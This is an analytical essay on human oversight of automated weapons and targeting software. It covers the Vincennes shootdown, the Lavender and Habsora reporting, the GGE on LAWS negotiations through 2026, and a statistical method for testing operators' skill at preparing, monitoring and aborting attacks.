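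Some later analysts have suggested that the crew looked at data for a different aircraft. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then adopted 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. A British ship's data link soon assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one operator on the *Vincennes* called up that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots and the airliner at about 385. Two crew members remembered the supposed attacker flying at about 445 to 450 knots. The investigators found that the data link had never confused the two tracks, but this does not rule out a crew member calling up the old number.

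The system's design made all these mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, so he depended on someone reading it aloud. The investigators recommended adding altitude to those screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, traces both the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents to flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop their systems.

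Stress, confusion and poor displays may well have combined. If so, the case suggests that stress impairs some parts of experts' skill more than others. The crew could still track the aircraft, issue warnings and fire accurately, but they did much worse at questioning a conclusion that everyone around them shared.

### Could better monitoring have saved the airliner?

The crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was watching the same aircraft. The captain noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. Two crew members recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing this. The aircraft could therefore be identified correctly from the available data. But the *Sides* is not a fair comparison, because the aircraft was not heading for the ship and the ship was not in a gun battle.

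Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked from that distance. He blamed the lack of time and the unanswered warnings, among other things, and held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The investigators found no negligence by American personnel, but they belonged to the same armed forces as the crew.

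Better monitoring would probably have corrected the report and might well have saved the airliner. If the adviser had looked at the readout and told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing, Rogers might have held fire again, as he had already done once because the evidence was incomplete. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. But he would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was coming closer and did not answer, with less than a minute to make the final decision.

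The crew's skill could not have solved some problems. The ship had only one radio that could reach civilian pilots, and retuning it from the emergency frequency could take an hour. The pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to that frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The investigators recommended training crews against targets that flew like airliners, to build the skill this crew most lacked. They also recommended moving the air routes to reduce the need for that skill.

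### When the machine proposes faster than people can check

The crews of Patriot and the *Vincennes* decided about one aircraft at a time. Software that proposes ground targets can give reviewers hundreds of decisions. The reviewers usually don't face an incoming missile, so they could take longer over each decision, but whether they do depends on how many proposals arrive and what their commanders expect.

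Sharkey holds that control of an attack requires understanding, time to deliberate and a quick way to call it off. The reviewer needs enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and whom else the attack might harm. A reviewer who has time only to identify the target has not really decided whether to attack.

In *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, Faris (2026) argues that the limit on human control depends on how many options for attack a system produces in a given time, compared with how long people need to examine each one, rather than on how sophisticated the software is.

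In a hypothetical example of where skill helps, two reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 1,200 minutes. A novice needs 30 minutes to check a proposal properly, and an expert needs 20.

| Proposals a day | Minutes available for each | Can two novices keep up? | Can two experts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 20 | No | Yes |
| 600 | 2 | No | No |

Replacing the novices with experts solves the problem at 60 proposals a day but makes almost no difference at 600, because even an expert needs time to find recent images of a building and learn who is inside. The army would need 20 experts to check all 600.

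The two experts could also check 60 of the 600 proposals properly and leave the other 540 unchecked. If nobody attacks an unchecked target, the only loss is speed. Two experts are therefore too few only when someone insists on clearing the list, or when leaving a proposal unchecked is itself dangerous. It is dangerous in defence against a large missile attack, where Faris accepts that the physics of incoming missiles calls for a high degree of automation. Decisions about which people or buildings to bomb are seldom as urgent, except when a target is about to move or attack.

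Preparation is the best time to control the ratio of proposed targets to review time. Whoever sets the software's threshold for proposing a target in effect decides how long reviewers will have for each one. A commander who lowers the threshold to get more targets gives each reviewer less time per target and probably more wrong proposals to catch.

An approval can go out of date, so someone has to check again shortly before the attack. This doubles the work, so a reviewer who could handle at most 60 proposals a day could then handle only 30.

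### Israel, Iran and the disputed figures

Faris rates Israel's capability for generating targets with AI as high and documented, but Iran's as undetermined. The two countries are closest in capability in autonomous platforms and drone swarms, where Faris thinks the problem of control is most acute. The study relies on public sources, which lack the evidence to link particular strikes to particular systems, so it cannot show that hurried review caused any particular death in the confrontation between Israel and Iran.

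Most of what outsiders know about how people review AI-generated targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli military said it was using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly. It said that analysts reviewed the system's recommendations, and that the aim was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's identification completely. High agreement could mean that the machine was accurate, but automation bias would also produce it.

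More serious allegations concern a second system, Lavender. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and its partner *Local Call*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, reviewers often checked little more than whether the target was a man, although the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

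The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions.

A list of 37,000 names does not by itself show that the review was hasty. At 30 minutes per name, checking the list would take 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. At 20 seconds per name, it would take about 206 hours. The two accounts differ most on how long people spent on each name and what they looked at, which the size of the list does not show.

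If the officers' account is right, more skilled reviewers would probably have changed little, because workload and orders would have kept them from using their skill. An expert might spot an obvious mistake in 20 seconds but could not investigate who a person was or who lived with them. If the military's account is right, the analysts' skill mattered a great deal, because they had to judge the evidence for themselves. Records of review times and rejected proposals, with the reasons for rejection, would help show which account is more accurate.

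## Rules for weapon operators and tests of their skill

International rules could require armed forces to record how people review targets and to show that those people are good at it. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafts texts by consensus, so any of the treaty's 128 member states can block one.

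### Training and understanding in the December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, contains wording that had provisional consensus in the group. Its central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the kind and amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation.

The draft's measures relate to all three of the operator's tasks. For preparation, states should limit a weapon's target types, area, duration and number of engagements, so that the people responsible for its use can anticipate and control its effects. For monitoring, they should provide understandable interfaces and do what they can to prevent automation bias. For timing, they should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself, so a weapon that no operator can stop could still comply.

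The draft also says that states should train operators and commanders to understand their instructions and what the weapon can and cannot do in the circumstances where they expect to use it. An army could satisfy this with a good course and no examination. The draft calls for tests, including realistic simulations, to learn about the weapon, but it does not require anyone to score the operators.

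Campaigners have not pressed for more than this. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a treaty, welcomed the measures on interfaces and training and called users' functional understanding "a key component of meaningful human control". However, an operator can understand that a weapon misidentifies vehicles in fog and still fail to notice when it does.

The draft arguably requires skill without using the word. If the people responsible must be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, someone who cannot do so should not be using it. The ICRC reads existing law similarly. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, it told the group that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects, though the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. These abilities are skills in the sense used here, so on this reading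 the rules require skill but provide no way to check whether a particular operator has it.

### What had changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Some of the changes since December affect operators.

| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes up the weapon | Weapons and components that are "functionally integrated" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
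| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Understanding | States ensure that people understand the weapon's limits and effects | People can understand the weapon's use and effects |
| Making and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" from this | The chair dropped the paragraph the day before adoption |

The first change could make it harder to say what an operator has to know. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that components can "operate together" in a loose network. One sensor may find the target, another may confirm it, and a separate machine may attack. The combination may be different next time. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one. If Sari is right, an operator who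 trained with one combination may go into combat with another that makes different mistakes.

Under the December text, states were to ensure that people understood the weapon, partly by training them. In a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair explains that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would instead ensure that the system *can* be understood. This small change in wording has a large effect, because a clear manual that nobody has read might satisfy the revised text. No government can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon, but it can find out a good deal by testing the operator.

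Delegations argued most about control and judgement. The old phrase, "human judgement and control", seems to apply "human" to both nouns. Read on its own, the new phrase, "control and human judgement", requires only the judgement to be human. The British delegation supported the change because human control is only one kind of control a lawful operation may need. Israel's delegation thought the old phrase suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it runs, whereas people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one, in Greece's case because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

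Bangladesh's delegate said another phrase in that paragraph, which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", should not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. The objection is convincing for the last few seconds before an interceptor launches, but much less so for a loitering munition that circles for two hours, because a designer could give its operator a way to abort the attack.

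The new word order may be no worse for judging operators. An American delegation once used "control" for the power to affect a machine and "judgement" for the skilled part, and the new phrase still leaves the skilled part to humans. But Israel's examples of judgement all come before the weapon starts to act. If a state limits human judgement to that stage, its operators need to be very good at preparing, because nobody will correct their mistakes later.

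Participants in the final session also disagreed about limits. The December draft had listed the number of engagements among the things to restrict, but the chair's text no longer mentioned it. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back. The ICRC also noted that the measures set no numerical limits, such as a maximum area or duration. With no agreed figures even for the machine, a common pass mark for operators seems unlikely soon.

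### The Review Conference

The experts could only make recommendations, and the treaty's Seventh Review Conference had to decide in November 2026 what to do with their text. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other major military powers opposed one. Instead, the group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. Only after that will states decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

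Supporters of binding rules, who argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind, had hoped for more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disputes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the experts' report as falling short of the progress they had made but sufficient to start negotiations.

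The ICRC wants a treaty with two limits that the experts' text lacks. In a working paper for the final session, ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A school occupied by soldiers can also be a military objective, but only while they use it. The second limit would spare operators some of their hardest judgements, because a tank remains a military objective after the weapon is released. On 18 November the ICRC urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

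The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia holds that existing law already fully covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that they could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control is an important means of complying with the law, but would leave the form of that control to each state.

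Another United Nations transcript records the conditions on which Türkiye joined the consensus in September. Its delegate said the words "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, and did not want the text to impose that treaty's duties indirectly.

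Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided in November, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. A rule on operators' skill might divide states less than a ban would, because a government that wants to keep autonomous weapons also benefits from having people who can use them. But a state that wants each government to choose its own form of control would probably resist an international pass mark, though it might more easily accept a duty to test operators and keep the results.

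### American and British rules

National rules can be more specific, and armed forces have to follow those of their own country. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic tests of the system. For people, the same passage provides that training, doctrine and procedures "will be established".

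Together these measures must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy and will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. The passage mentions tests for the machine but only training for the operator, although one could argue that the training must be good enough to provide its share of that confidence.

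The department was preparing an update in July 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended using it to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Tighter definitions would help establish which kind of weapon an operator has to be good at supervising.

British policy puts slightly more emphasis on skill. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires personnel to be suitably trained and competent to operate or understand the AI tools they work with. "Competent" is a stronger word than "trained" because competence depends on how well a person performs. However, the policy is a statement of principles and does not specify what level of performance is required or what test would measure it.

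These rules allow an armed force to test its operators. The December draft already recommends realistic simulations of the weapon in use, and the force could use the same simulations to score its operators at little extra cost.

### What to test

A test has to cover the tasks the operator will have. For example, someone who programs a weapon that cannot be recalled needs a hard test on preparing an attack but no test on aborting one.

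| Task | What the operator does in the test | What counts as an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing | Writes the limits and stopping conditions for a mission | In simulation, the weapon attacks something it should not, or returns without doing a job it could safely have done |
| Monitoring | Supervises a mission in which something important may change | The operator misses the change, or reports one that did not happen |
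| Timing | Starts, holds, fires or aborts | The operator does the wrong thing, or the right thing too late to matter |

A computer can run one mission plan a thousand times with different weather, traffic and enemy behaviour. This tests the plan thoroughly but is weak evidence of the operator's skill, because the operator may have been lucky or have seen a similar mission before. An operator who has written 20 plans has been tested 20 times, however many times each plan was simulated.

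Monitoring is harder to score because much of it can't be observed. Mica Endsley developed a method in which the simulation freezes without warning, the screens go blank, and the operator answers questions such as where each aircraft is, what it is doing and where it will be in a minute. An assessor can use the answers to score perception, comprehension and projection separately, and to check whether an operator who took the right action knew why. The freezes interrupt the work, so an assessor should test timing in other sessions.

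The test must include hidden faults in the machine, because agreeing with a machine that is always right neither teaches operators anything nor shows how skilled they are. Some faults should look normal on the screen, such as a vehicle misidentified with high confidence. Others should come from the connections between machines, such as a position report that is ten minutes old. The faults should also be new to the operator, since Patriot crews kept making mistakes when tests departed from the script.

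It is hard to decide how often to insert faults, because faults in half the trials give plenty of data but put the operator on guard. In a visual search experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, so that screeners see them during ordinary work. An armed force could do the same on a training system, but doing it with a live weapon would be reckless.

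### Cases where the right act is to hold fire

Many trials should require the operator to hold fire or abort. One could present an airliner that left late, is climbing steadily and does not answer the radio. Another could present a building that was empty when a commander approved it as a target but now has people in it.

Some trials must also call for prompt action, because otherwise an operator who never fired would get full marks. The assessor should score the two kinds of trial separately, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other in a combined score.

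Lawyers and experienced commanders need to agree on the right answer to each case before the test. In some cases they won't, because the law forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and competent people weigh the two differently. An assessor can still use such a case to see whether the operator noticed the civilians and asked how many there were, but should not count the operator's final decision as an error.

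### How many trials

An operator who makes no errors in 20 independent trials may still have a substantial error rate. Someone whose true error rate is *p* completes *n* trials without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true error rate of 14%, the chance of 20 trials without an error is 0.86^20, or about 5%, so a perfect score rules out only error rates of about 14% or higher at the usual 95% confidence. An operator with a true error rate of 10% has a 12% chance of a perfect score.

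To find the number of clean trials needed to rule out a given rate, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 1%, this gives −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the operator needs 299 clean trials. The rule of three, a statistical approximation, is that *n* clean trials rule out error rates above about 3 ÷ *n*.

| To show an error rate below | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if the operator makes one error |
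| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. If holding fire was correct in only four of the 20 trials, an operator who got all four right could still wrongly fire in up to 53% of such cases (1 − 0.05^(1/4), at 95% confidence). An assessor who cares most about wrongful attacks should use most of the trials to test cases where attacking is wrong.

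The trials must also be independent. Ten versions of one scenario that differ only in the colour of the truck or the time of day may all test the same piece of knowledge. In the worst case, an operator who gets one version right gets all ten right, and 300 trials built from 30 situations provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials. A perfect score would then rule out only error rates above about 9.5%, rather than those above 1%.

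Testing an operator on 300 cases that call for holding fire and 300 that call for action would take 100 hours at ten minutes a trial. That is practical for a small number of people who supervise very dangerous weapons, but not as a monthly check on every operator.

Pooling the results of many operators saves time, but it measures their average error rate rather than each person's. If 30 operators take ten trials each and nobody makes an error, their average error rate is probably below 1%, but one of them could still be bad. If 29 never made an error and one wrongly attacked in 20% of cases, the average would be 0.7%, and the weak operator would have an 11% chance of getting through ten trials undetected. It is sensible to use pooled results to check whether the training works, then give longer tests to the operators whose mistakes would do the most harm.

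Strict tests also reject good operators. A person who errs only once in 500 cases has a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. If the test instead has 473 trials and allows one error, that person's chance of passing rises to 76%, and the test still rejects people with an error rate of 1% or more about 95% of the time. The assessor should fix the number of trials and allowed errors before the test begins. Otherwise, the assessor may be tempted to add trials after an error until the record looks good again.

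### Comparison with the machine alone

An operator's high test score may be due to the machine rather than the operator's skill. To separate the operator's contribution from the machine's, the assessor can run the same scenarios without the operator and compare the results case by case.

In a hypothetical test of 200 scenarios, the machine makes 20 mistakes alone and 12 with an operator. The operator corrects 12 of the machine's mistakes but introduces 4 new ones by interfering when the machine is right. Only these 16 cases are evidence of the operator's effect, because the result is the same in the other 184. If the operator's interventions were as likely to do harm as good, at least 12 of the 16 would be corrections about 4% of the time. So the operator probably helped, but the evidence from the 200 scenarios is modest.

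The result also depends on how often the machine fails. In this test it was wrong in 10% of cases because the assessor had inserted faults. Suppose that in service it is wrong in 1% of cases. In 1,000 uses it would make 10 mistakes, and the operator would correct 60% of them, leaving 4. But the operator would also get wrong about 2.2% of the cases the machine gets right, adding about 22 mistakes, so there would be 26 mistakes with the operator and 10 without.

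If the 22 cases are needless aborts, they may be acceptable in exchange for preventing 6 wrongful attacks. But if some are attacks the machine would not have made, the operator is dangerous. The assessor should therefore weight the results by the failure rate expected in service and count wrongful attacks separately from needless aborts.

Sometimes the comparison will show that the operator adds no benefit. The machine may still be good enough to use, but its owners could not then cite the operator as evidence of human control. They would have to show that people control it in some other way, such as by setting its limits and planning its mission.

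### Retesting

Passing a test shows only that an operator was skilled enough on that day, with that version of the system. New software can remove the errors an operator has learned to catch and introduce others. The December draft recommends a new legal review of a weapon after any modification that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets. It would make sense to retest operators after the same modifications. A new sensor elsewhere in the network should also prompt a retest, even if the operator's own console has not changed.

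A full retest after every update would be impractical. The assessor could instead test some operators who passed on the old version, concentrating on cases the update affects. If their scores on those cases fall, all operators need more training and a longer test. If the scores do not fall, a short check may be enough for the other operators.

Operators should also be retested after gaps in practice. Some skills fade faster than others, so no general rule gives the right interval. An armed force could find the interval for a particular weapon by testing some operators after one month without practice, others after three and others after six. Airlines already bring pilots back to the simulator for checks, commonly once or twice a year.

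Crews need to be retested together. After crew members changed posts aboard the *Vincennes*, for example, checking individual certificates would not have revealed the new weakness at one post.

### What a test cannot reproduce

A simulator test cannot make operators believe that a missile will hit their ship in a minute, because they know that nobody will die. Testers can probably make the test more informative by adding noise, fatigue, conflicting reports and an impatient superior on the radio. The *Vincennes* crew had performed well in exercises but made their worst mistakes in a real battle.

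Boredom is almost as hard to simulate. A person who sits a two-hour test expects something to happen during it, whereas a real operator may wait for months. Unannounced trials during ordinary shifts reproduce boredom better, but at one per shift, 299 trials would take well over a year of shifts, and the operator's skill could change in the meantime.

An enemy will look for weaknesses the testers have overlooked. Having people play the enemy and study an operator's habits between sessions is better than using a fixed set of scenarios, but these players still know only what their own side knows. Testers also can't simulate machine faults they don't know about, as Bainbridge warned.

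It is also hard to test whether an operator will refuse to approve a target. A trainee who refuses in an exercise risks a low mark at most, but in a war the same person may face a commander who wants the list cleared by evening. Records from real operations can provide some of the missing evidence if they show how often operators reject proposed targets, what happens to the operators who do, and how many approved targets turn out to have been wrong. To find out how many were wrong, investigators would have to check a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about.
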